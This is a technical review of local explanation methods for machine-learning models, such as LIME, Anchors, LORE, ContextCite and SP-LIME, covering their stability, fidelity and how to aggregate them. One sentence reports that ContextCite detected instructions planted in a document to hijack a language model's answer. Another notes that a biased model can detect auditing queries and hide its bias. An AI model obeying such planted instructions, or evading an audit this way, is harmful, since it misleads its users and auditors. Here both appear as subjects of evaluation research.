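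The method varies the rest of the input differently for each type of data. In text, it replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. In images, it covers the superpixels outside the rule with parts of another photograph. The Inception network still predicted "beagle" when the dog's face appeared under water or in the sky. Another system answered questions about a photograph of a dog. For one question, the anchor was only the word "What", and the system still answered "dog" when the question was changed to ask about the floor.

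Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new inputs, or to choose "I don't know". On a dataset about people's incomes, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. But they answered only 43% of the questions with an anchor, against 89% with LIME. They therefore answered about 43% of all questions correctly with an anchor and 61% with LIME, though they also gave many more wrong answers with LIME. By the same calculation, LIME also led to more correct answers on the other three tasks. Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they did not know. After a second explanation, the gap on the income data narrowed, with 87% of answers right for anchors and 90% for LIME.

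Unlike LIME's weights, an anchor specifies which inputs it covers. Anyone can check whether a new review contains both "not" and "bad". But the anchor's precision may be lower on new reviews, because the method measured it on variants of one sentence. "The acting was not bad, but I left after ten minutes" satisfies the rule, and the model may well call it negative. Precision carries over better for tables, because the altered copies take the values that the anchor doesn't fix from real rows. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to unseen rows from three datasets, the average precision was between 93% and 99.7%.

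Some anchors are also too narrow to be useful for other inputs. When a model predicted, with a probability of only 0.57, that one person earned more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of the twelve columns. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that their image anchors cannot be compared across images. A method that counts anchors over many documents may have to simplify them first. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* tests one word at a time, so neither "not" nor "bad" would count as an anchor in the example.

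### Sampling near the decision boundary: LORE and ABLE

LIME scatters its copies without regard to where the model's decision changes. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) object in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* that a surrogate fitted to such copies may describe the decision badly. Their method for tables, LORE, generates its copies with a genetic algorithm. It starts from duplicates of the row, swaps and alters their values over ten generations, and favours copies that remain close to the original. One run also favours copies that get the same decision as the original, and another favours copies that get the opposite decision, so the final set is balanced. LORE then fits a decision tree to this set.

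In one LORE example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 has been refused a loan. The clerk's path through the decision tree gives the rule that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less are refused. LORE then looks for the paths to approval that require the fewest changes to the clerk's details. Two paths require only one change, either an income above 900 or a different kind of job, and LORE reports both.

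On a credit dataset, LORE's trees matched the black box's predictions with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for a single tree fitted to the whole test set. Guidotti and colleagues scored the trees on the same data they had fitted them to, which inflates both scores. LORE's rules suit aggregation because a condition such as "income at most 900" means the same in every row and defines where the rule applies. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues proposed merging similar local rules into a global explanation.

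*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its surrogate only to points at the model's decision boundary. It draws 150 points very close to the row and pushes each one across the boundary with an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips the model's decision. A second attack pushes the point just back across. A logistic regression fitted to the resulting pairs then traces the boundary between them.

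Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, the best version of ABLE had an average $R^2$ of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME. But that version uses the network's gradients, so it is not model-agnostic. The one version that needs only queries averaged 0.83 and took two to four seconds per explanation, about 20 times as long as LIME. Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood is small, and a linear model fits a small region more easily, so part of the difference in $R^2$ may come from how the points were chosen.

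ABLE's coefficients describe what would flip the decision. If the row is far from the boundary, they describe points quite unlike it. Their size probably depends on how tightly the pairs enclose the boundary, and the output doesn't show how far the linear surrogate remains accurate. For aggregation, ABLE therefore has the same two gaps as LIME, even where its surrogate is more accurate.

### Explaining the output of a language model

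These methods work unchanged when the classifier is a language model, but the queries become slow. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. Anchors took an average of 513 seconds per explanation, or about six days for a thousand reviews.

MAnchors cuts this to 59 seconds by storing an unfinished rule from each search and reusing it for similar texts. It replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text. For example, it might replace "best", from a review praising a film, with "nice", from a sentence about a helpful person. It then adds words until the rule is precise enough. The replacement step is a rudimentary correspondence between different inputs, and because the method then tests the new rule, a bad match mostly makes the rule longer. The average rule grew from 4.3 words to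 5.4. Yu and colleagues found smaller speedups, of three to five times, for Gemma-2-2B on two other classification datasets.

To explain a model's free-text output, one must first choose a number to explain, such as a yes-or-no property of the output or the probability that the model would produce a given response again. The Anchors paper used a yes-or-no property, whether a translation system translated "This" as the Portuguese word "Esta". It found that the English words "This", "is" and "question" were enough to produce "Esta", which is the feminine form, because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used the probability of the response to find out which parts of a supplied document had led a model to its answer.

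ContextCite treats each sentence of the document as a component. It makes copies of the document and removes a random selection of sentences from each, half of them on average. For each copy, it computes the model's probability of generating the original response given the shortened document. If a user selects one statement in the response, it instead computes the probability of that statement, given the shortened document and the response up to that point. It converts each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a Lasso regression without a kernel. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a document of 98 sentences. So few can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

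Converting to log-odds can change a word's apparent effect. In the "not bad" example, the Shapley values on the log-odds scale are 1.59 for "not" and −0.20 for "bad". On this scale "bad" counts against a positive label, although it had no effect on the probability for the same model and review.

With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried on question answering and summarisation, including removing one sentence at a time. They tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. When they planted instructions in a document to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. A high weight means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, not that it supports the statement, so a sentence the model misread should still score highly. The method also needs the model's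 probability for a fixed text, so it can't be used with a service that returns only generated text.

Log-odds do not put weights for different responses on one scale. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so small changes accumulate over a long answer, and a weight of 2 means less for a page of text than for a single word. The choice of components matters as much for combining weights. A sentence in a user's document may never occur again, which would leave no other weights to average with its own. But if a system retrieves passages from a fixed library and the method removes whole passages, the same passage can be a component in hundreds of answers, and its weights can be averaged without first working out which components correspond.

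## How stable and how faithful is one local explanation?

A local explanation can fail in three ways. Two runs on the same input can produce different explanations, because each run draws its own randomly altered copies of the input. The surrogate can fit the model poorly near the input, even if every run produces the same explanation. And the copies can be so unlike real inputs that the model's outputs on them reveal little about its behavior on real ones. More queries reduce the differences between runs, but they do much less to fix a poor fit or unrealistic copies.

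### Different answers on repeated runs

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign breast tumours from malignant ones from 30 features. They picked one test case at random and ran LIME on it 100 times. Each run used 1,000 samples and chose five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and even those changed rank between runs.

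Zhou and colleagues measured this disagreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. Across 50 tumour cases, the five-feature lists had an average overlap of 0.80. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from hospital records, the average was only 0.34, so two runs typically shared two or three features out of five. That network had 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time), which leaves many candidates of similar importance. These tests used a fifth of the software's default number of samples, so results at the default setting should be somewhat steadier.

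Part of the instability comes from choosing a short list of features. Zhou and colleagues show this with the model $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, where the three inputs are independent. Ordinary least squares would recover these coefficients exactly from a handful of samples. But the Lasso adds features in order of their correlation with the output, which it has to estimate from a random sample. With 1,000 samples, it added $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs, and in those runs a list limited to two features would have included $x_3$ instead of $x_2$.

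Their remedy tests at every step whether there are enough samples to decide. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain, and let $s^2/n$ be the estimated variance of their difference with $n$ samples. The method accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},$$

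where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if one tolerates a 5% risk that a repeat run would reverse the order. The 2 allows for random error in both runs. If the gap is too small, the method calculates how many samples it needs and starts again. If 1,000 samples leave a 20% risk of reversal, it needs about 3,800. If they leave a 45% risk, it needs about 170,000. No number of samples can separate two features that matter equally, so the method also needs an upper limit.

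With a limit of 100,000 samples, the overlap for the sepsis network rose from 0.34 to 0.99. With a limit of 10,000, the overlap for the tumour model rose only from 0.80 to 0.84.

Stability also depends on the model and the length of the input. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on predictions from sequences of events. LIME's stability for one classifier was a poor predictor of its stability for another (correlation of about 0.43). Stability fell as sequences got longer for a neural network (correlation of −0.66), but the trend was weak for a tree-based model (−0.16).

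Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared LIME with Kernel SHAP on a random forest that predicted whether 120 people had high incomes. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs, but Kernel SHAP had an advantage because it used 60,000 model outputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Patel then rounded each person's age to the middle of a coarse band before the model received it. In four of six versions of this test, LIME's weight for age changed no more than it did between repeated runs, so someone comparing a single explanation from before the rounding with one from after could have mistaken noise for an effect. The order of the 12 columns hardly changed, however, so this would matter little to a reader interested only in the ranking.

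A high stability score can also make an explanation seem more reliable than it is. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency for images as the average rank correlation between runs that all use the same regions. A good score shows that the random masks matter little, but a different segmentation could still change the explanation. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

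### What the weights settle on

As the number of samples grows, LIME's weights converge to fixed values, as Mardaoui and Garreau prove for text and Garreau and Mardaoui prove for images. Their guarantees are far too loose for choosing a sample size. For text, the required number of samples grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default kernel width, includes a factor of $e^{160}$. For images, it grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, and the factor is $e^{64}$. In practice the weights converge much sooner. For a linear model and a document with 29 distinct words, the weights from 100 runs with the default 5,000 samples agreed very well with the predicted values.

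The values they settle on can still be wrong. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg calculated them for tables, assuming that the black box is linear with slope $a_j$ for column $j$. Their formula for the average weight amounts to

$$w_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr).$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the average value of column $j$ among samples in the same bin as the input, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is its average among the other samples. Both averages use the sample weights. In this setting, a column that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its weight in the explanation is also zero, apart from noise.

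But the factor in brackets can distort the size of the weights. In the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, both columns have equally steep slopes, yet their average weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. The factor can even be zero. Suppose the samples average 5 inside the bin, 1 below it and 9 above it. If the samples below and above count equally, the outside average is also 5, so the column gets a weight of zero however steep its slope.

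The kernel width affects how much each side counts. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second column disappeared from the explanation while the first kept a nonzero weight. They measured the distance between the actual values in the rows, whereas the software compares masks by default, so the same width might not have the same effect there. But the width can matter with the software's default distance too. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

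Even when the black box is linear, the surrogate generally gives the wrong output for the row it is explaining, however many samples it is fitted to. It uses only the bin each value falls in, so it predicts the output for a row made up of the average values in those bins. If a value is 2.1 and the samples in its bin average 4.5, the surrogate treats it as 4.5. The errors from different columns cancel only by chance.

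LIME also distorts explanations of text models, but less severely. Many text models rescale the word values in each document to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the values of the rest. If the kernel is wide and no word dominates, LIME's weights for a linear model of this kind are about 1.36 times each word's actual contribution, which exaggerates every effect but preserves the ranking of the words.

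For images, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along a path from a blurred version of the picture to the original. For a small network with one hidden layer, the two methods' top five superpixels had an average overlap of 0.99. For Inception, the overlap was 0.35, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. So LIME's weights partly reflect how the model responds to pictures along that whole path.

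### Why a narrower neighbourhood can make things worse

Narrowing the kernel to fix a poor local fit can backfire, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME*, a different method from Zhou's of the same name. They explained a random forest trained on wine data, and at a kernel width of 0.1 every feature weight was zero. Nearly all the sample weight had gone to the original row, and a single row cannot show how any feature affects the prediction.

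In the "not bad" example, a very narrow kernel gave weights of +0.7 and +0.4, not zeros. That calculation included every mask and had no ridge penalty. With the penalty, narrow kernels behave differently. Take a single word whose deletion lowers the output by 0.4. Let $W$ be the total sample weight of the copies without the word, and suppose the intact copies count for far more. With the software's default penalty of 1, the word's weight is about

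$$0.4 \times \frac{W}{W+1}.$$

This is 0.396 if $W$ is 100, but only 0.036 if $W$ is 0.1. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that LIME does not need the penalty, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and the model's outputs contain no noise.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces LIME's instability on images to the same problem. In one of its examples, two runs had an overlap below 0.4 despite using 16,384 samples each. But the paper measures distance by the number of missing superpixels. At a width of 0.25, this gives a copy missing 10 of 20 superpixels a sample weight of about $10^{-70}$. The same copy gets a weight of 0.5 with the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, so this account of the instability doesn't fit the default settings.

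Their remedy is to sample copies near the original more often, instead of sampling evenly and then giving most copies almost no weight. This approaches the same result with far fewer samples, but it doesn't help when the kernel is extremely narrow. At a width of 0.25, their formula would remove each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million, so nearly every copy would be the original picture.

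Visani and colleagues found that, on a toy model with one input, wider kernels made the weights steadier but the fit worse. To balance the two, their method lets the user choose an acceptable $R^2$, such as 0.9, and then searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The search took 60 runs of LIME in their example.

Gaudel and colleagues instead changed the copies, fading components slightly rather than removing them. For an image, their method blends each superpixel with black by a small random amount, and all copies count equally. As the fading gets weaker, the weights approach the model's slopes at the input instead of shrinking to zero. With the best width for each method, the average $R^2$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for one network on small photographs, but did not improve for another network on handwritten digits (0.57 against 0.56). As with ABLE, some of the gain may come from fitting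 a smaller region.

The repair usually fails for decision trees. Their output changes in steps, so slight fading usually leaves it unchanged and all the weights are zero again. The method also doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly deleted. Even where it works, a slope measures the effect of a small change, which can differ from the effect of removal. If a network already gives "wolf" a probability close to 1, dimming the snow a little may have no effect, even though removing it would change the prediction.

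The best width can also vary between inputs. For three inputs to the same network, Gaudel and colleagues found best widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. A single width would suit some inputs badly, but separate widths would produce weights that describe neighbourhoods of very different sizes.

Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE, which fits its surrogate at the decision boundary, with LIME and three of its variants. Versions of ABLE ranked best for stability in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset and network, with ties in four cases. This is among the stronger recent results, though ABLE's stable explanations describe the boundary rather than the input itself.

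### Samples unlike any real input

Tables often store occupation as a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation. Patel points out that LIME varies these columns independently, so it creates people with two occupations or none. Treating occupation as one column with many possible values avoids this, but LIME still draws the occupation without regard to the other columns, so it could create a 17-year-old who is a retired surgeon. *Regional Explanations* (2026) also criticises the usual sampling for ignoring dependencies between columns, which can make explanations inconsistent.

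Training does little to make a model's outputs sensible on impossible rows, so those outputs may be arbitrary. A developer can also make them misleading on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a biased model can detect LIME's altered rows and give unbiased outputs for them, so LIME's explanations look harmless even though the model is still biased on real rows.

In images, the copies are unrealistic because of the grey or blurred patches, and they are also far from the original. Tan and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet photograph is about 70% as far from one of LIME's copies as it is from a completely black image. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes filling the gaps with content from a generative model, so that the result looks like a real photograph. This has the same drawback as the text variant that swaps words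 for similar ones. If a patch of snow is replaced by more snow, it will get little weight even if the classifier relies on snow.

The choice of samples can greatly change how stable and faithful an explanation appears. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared standard LIME with a version that draws its samples differently and repairs them, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, standard LIME chose the same top features in every run, but with the changed samples the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. A measure of faithfulness also changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new sampling from that of the repairs, but it shows that perfect agreement between runs may depend on how the samples are made.

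### Which errors survive more computing and averaging

The random error in a weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Other errors respond differently:

| Source of error | Do more samples help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of copies | Yes | Drawing more copies near the input |
| Nearly equal features competing for a short list | Slowly, and not for exact ties | Reporting all the weights |
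| Fixed ridge penalty | Yes | Removing the penalty |
| Kernel width | No | Comparing several widths |
| Linear surrogate | No | Adding terms for pairs, or using a tree |
| Replacement values and unrealistic copies | No | Comparing several ways of making copies |

The "not bad" example had no random error, because the calculation used all four masks, but the weight of "bad" was still 0 or 0.13 depending on the kernel. $R^2$ does not reliably reveal such changes. In Patel's experiment, LIME's $R^2$ stayed almost constant across conditions in which its weights changed.

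Averaging over many inputs works much like adding samples. Suppose a word occurs in $N$ reviews, and its estimated weight in review $i$ is

$$\hat w_i = w_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the effect one wants to know, $b_i$ is the error built into the method, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If the runs are independent, the random error of the average has a standard deviation of $\tau/\sqrt{N}$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and 400 reviews, that is only 0.005. A built-in error of 0.05 in every review remains 0.05 in the average.

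Explanations can therefore be noisier when they are averaged over many inputs than when someone reads only one. For the same number of queries, it may be better to explain 400 reviews with 1,000 samples each than 80 reviews with 5,000 each, since the larger set also covers more of the model's behaviour. But the average must keep the signs of the weights, because taking absolute values stops random errors from cancelling and makes features look more important than they are. It should also include all the weights, not just those in each explanation's short list of top features. A feature is more likely to be listed when random error has exaggerated its weight, so an average of only the listed weights will tend to be too large.

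Built-in errors that differ between inputs may partly cancel when explanations are averaged. Errors that are in the same direction for every input do not cancel. For example, LIME's default filling can give near-zero weights to smooth patches of snow. If snow decides the prediction, averaging over a thousand photographs would then give a very precise estimate of its weight, but one wrongly close to zero.

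## Can a few selected explanations stand for the whole model?

For tabular data, a few local explanations can often describe most of what a model does. There is less evidence for text, and images need extra work before the same methods apply. Some methods pick a few explanations for a person to read, while others merge similar explanations into a short list of rules or linear models. All of them rely on inputs that share columns, such as age or income, so that a weight or condition in one explanation corresponds to one in another.

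### How SP-LIME picks explanations

The 2016 LIME paper included SP-LIME (short for "submodular pick"), a method for selecting which explanations to show. It first explains every input, so it reduces the reader's work but not the number of queries to the model. It then arranges the explanations in a table $W$ with one row per document and one column per word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of LIME's weight for word $j$ in document $i$, or zero if the explanation doesn't include that word.

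Each word gets an importance equal to the square root of its column total:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

The square root keeps common words from dominating. A word with the same weight in 100 documents is ten times as important as a word with that weight in one document, whereas without the square root it would be 100 times as important. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this formula to give higher scores to words that explain many documents, though other formulas would also do that.

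The coverage of a set $V$ of documents is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]\, I_j$$

A word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The aim is to find the set of $B$ documents with the highest coverage, where $B$ is the number of explanations the reader is willing to look at. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. SP-LIME adds one document at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. Adding a document never lowers coverage. Coverage is also submodular, which means that the gain from adding a given document never increases as the set grows. Given these two properties, this greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

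Here is an invented table with four documents and four words:

| Document | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Bible" | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Column total** | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 | |
| **Importance** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

With a budget of two, SP-LIME takes document 1 first. Document 2 would then add only 0.5, for "Host", because the reader has already seen "Posting". Document 3 would also add 0.5, and document 4 would add nothing, so the final coverage is 1.7. Documents 2 and 3 together would have covered all four words, for a total of 2.2. The greedy choice therefore reaches 77% of the best result, close to the guaranteed minimum of 75% for a budget of two. With a budget of three, SP-LIME covers all four words.

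The guarantee applies only to coverage, which is a rough measure of what a reader learns. A word with a weight of 0.01 counts as covered the same as one with a weight of 0.5. The table also drops the signs of the weights. Suppose "God" is evidence for Christianity in document 1 and for atheism in document 3. Once SP-LIME has selected document 1, showing the opposite case adds nothing to coverage, although the change of sign may be the most informative thing about the word.

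### What people did with the selected explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the class "Atheism". A classifier could label about a fifth of the texts almost perfectly from this one irrelevant word. Measuring accuracy on held-out posts doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same pattern. The April 2016 post *LIME* mentions a telltale word that appeared in almost 20% of the test documents, only two of them from "Christianity". This helps explain why the original classifier did better than the cleaned version (trained without many such words) on held-out posts, but worse on new web pages.

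In one study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which of these two classifiers would do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each person saw both classifiers' explanations of six documents side by side, with at most six words per explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or the simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, and the documents were either random or selected by submodular pick. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants.

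People in all four groups were good at identifying the better classifier. Those who saw selected documents did much better than those who saw random ones, whichever method produced the explanations. Most participants said they chose the classifier that used more meaningful words. But they only had to choose between two classifiers, and one or two explanations with "Posting" at the top could be enough for that. The task didn't test whether six documents gave people an accurate picture of either model.

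A simulation suggests that how explanations are selected matters most when the user sees only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word was twice as common in one class as in the other (20% against 10%), but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 on the test data. A simulated user saw some explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial word in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Over 800 runs, the user chose the forest with higher test accuracy more often with SP-LIME than with random selection, especially when shown few explanations. Unlike a real person, the simulated user recognised every artificial word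 it saw.

The word-removal study required more work from participants. Ten Mechanical Turk workers started with the worse newsgroup classifier. Each saw ten documents, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker. Five new people then repeated the task for each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 new ones, and a final round with five people per classifier produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work over the three rounds.

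Accuracy on the web pages rose even though the workers never saw them, and it rose more with documents selected by SP-LIME than with random ones. Over three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words with selected documents and 157 with random ones. Three rounds can show at most 300 different words, so workers with selected documents rejected, on average, at least two thirds of the words they saw. Part of SP-LIME's advantage is probably that its documents repeat fewer words, which gives workers more words to reject. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

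These studies suited SP-LIME because the shortcut was visible in single, frequent words. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that, without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often. Each name has its own column and may have a small total, even if names as a group matter a lot. SP-LIME has no column for "name of a frequent poster", so it could leave out most of these names.

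SP-LIME's selections are also not always more varied than random ones. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) compared sets of four inputs by the average distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the set. SP-LIME's choices were only slightly further apart than random ones when measured by their explanations (0.63 against 0.60), and were closer together when measured by the inputs themselves (3.20 against 3.75). SP-LIME does not maximise spread, but a reader who wants to see varied cases may care about it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects more broadly that local explanations provide only anecdotal evidence about a model. Choosing better examples helps, but a reader still can't tell from them how many other inputs each one represents.

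### Pulling linear models together: MAME

Merging can answer that question, because each merged explanation comes with the group of inputs it replaces. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, introduced MAME, which fits all the LIME models at once and penalises differences between them:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i,z)\bigl(f(z)-\theta_i^{\top}z\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr] + \beta\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert_2$$

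$\theta_i$ is the list of weights that explains input $x_i$, $N_i$ is the set of altered copies of $x_i$, and $\psi$ is the sample weight of a copy. The part in square brackets is an ordinary LIME fit with a Lasso penalty. The last term pulls the explanations of inputs $i$ and $j$ towards each other, with a strength that depends on $\beta$ and the chosen link $w_{ij}$.

Take two inputs whose separate explanations give income weights of 0.5 and 0.1. In a simplified version of the objective, MAME would minimise

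$$(\theta_1-0.5)^2+(\theta_2-0.1)^2+\beta\,|\theta_1-\theta_2|.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the weights stay at 0.5 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.2$ they move to 0.4 and 0.2, and at $\beta = 0.4$ they meet at 0.3 and stay together. As $\beta$ rises, more explanations merge, until one covers the whole dataset. Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that the explanations of two linked inputs never move further apart as $\beta$ increases. The merges form a tree with single inputs as its leaves, groups as its branches and a global explanation at its root. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. If the two income weights were 0.3 and −0.3, they would meet at zero, and income would drop out of the merged explanation.

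The links decide which explanations can merge directly. A user can link inputs that ought to have similar explanations. Ramamurthy and colleagues instead sorted the inputs by the black box's output in their tests on public datasets, and linked each one to the next. Two loan applicants with nearly equal predicted probabilities can then be linked, even if different features produced those probabilities.

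MAME was tested on a neural network that predicted pump failures from sensor readings at 2,500 oil wells. An expert recognised two of the four groups at one level of the tree. Both contained mostly the same type of pump, but one came from two manufacturers known for better pumps and the other from the remaining manufacturers. This is encouraging, though the expert had helped choose that level because there were four main manufacturers, and the two recognised groups matched what people already knew.

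A study with 30 data scientists compared MAME with SP-LIME and with a method called Two Step, which computes LIME explanations first and then clusters them. Each participant saw four summary explanations of a loan model. For each of ten applicants, they chose the most similar of the four groups and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment. Those with MAME chose the right group 7 times out of 10. The others averaged fewer than 3, about what random guessing would give. With MAME, the mean squared error of the probability guesses was 0.036, or a typical error of about 19 percentage points.

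The comparison is a little unfair to SP-LIME, which is designed to pick explanations that differ from one another, not typical members of groups. MAME also imitated the black box better than both rivals on four public classification datasets when there were few groups. But these tests used only ten altered copies per input, while LIME's default is 5,000. Separate explanations must be very noisy with so few copies. MAME's pooling would reduce that noise, so its advantage might shrink with more copies.

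### Merging rules: from LORE to GLocalX

Rules can merge in much the same way. Pedreschi and colleagues, who developed LORE, proposed starting with one rule per input and repeatedly replacing the two most similar rules with a more general one. This also produces a tree, from which the user keeps the level that best balances fidelity and number of rules. In a first test on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, about 50 rules imitated a random forest roughly as well as about 600 had.

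Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turned this proposal into a full method. GLocalX measures the similarity of two sets of rules as the number of rows that both cover divided by the number that either covers. It then merges the most similar pair with two operations:

- **Join** generalises rules with the same outcome. If one rule refuses loans to clerks aged 50 or over, and another to anyone aged 40 or over, the merged rule refuses anyone aged 40 or over. If two age ranges don't overlap, such as 20–30 and 50–60, the joined range also takes in the ages between them.
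- **Cut** separates rules with opposite outcomes. It leaves the more faithful rule alone and removes the overlap from the other, one column at a time.

The cut can remove cases outside the overlap. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the stronger rule refuses people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and the weaker one accepts people aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the weaker rule applies only to people aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. Neither rule now covers a 30-year-old who asks for 9,000, even though this person was never in the overlap.

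GLocalX keeps a merge only if it doesn't worsen the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises complexity, with complexity measured as the average rule length. It stops when no merge passes this test, then discards the least faithful rules. To predict a new row, it uses the most accurate rule that applies, or the majority class if no rule does.

For a random forest on the COMPAS data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which agreed with the forest on 86% of predictions. Three of the six are narrower versions of another rule with the same outcome, so they matter only when rules disagree. The printed outcomes may also be reversed. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, but the people predicted to reoffend had 9.9 prior offences on average, compared with 2.8 for the others. None of the rules mentions race,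 so a reader who saw only the rules would not learn that 70% of the people predicted to reoffend were African-American, compared with 50% of the others.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) finds sets of columns, such as age and income, that are often important together in the local explanations, instead of merging rules pair by pair. Within each set, it draws the smallest boxes that contain rows with one predicted class and no rows with another, then greedily picks a few boxes that cover the data. Each box is a rule, such as "age between 20 and 31 and income between 400 and 900". Because the method uses only the list of important columns from each explanation, not the size of the weights, it works with LIME, Kernel SHAP and other explainers, and a user can choose whichever gives the best rules. Müller and colleagues tested it on 50 models for each of 14 datasets and found suitable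 rules for nearly all 700. Testing many models per dataset is a strength because equally accurate models can differ in how easy they are to explain.

### Keeping a few local models: ExplainReduce

A local model fitted near one row may also work well for many others, in which case most of the local models are redundant. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, test this directly by applying every local model to every row. Let $g_i$ be the local model fitted for row $i$, and let $\ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))$ be its error on row $j$. A set $S$ of local models covers row $j$ if at least one of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ there:

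$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) \le \varepsilon\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

ExplainReduce can choose $k$ local models to maximise this coverage, or to minimise the average error $L(S)$ when each row uses its best model in $S$. A third option balances the two:

$$U(S) = \lambda\, C(S) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_0 - L(S)}{L_0}$$

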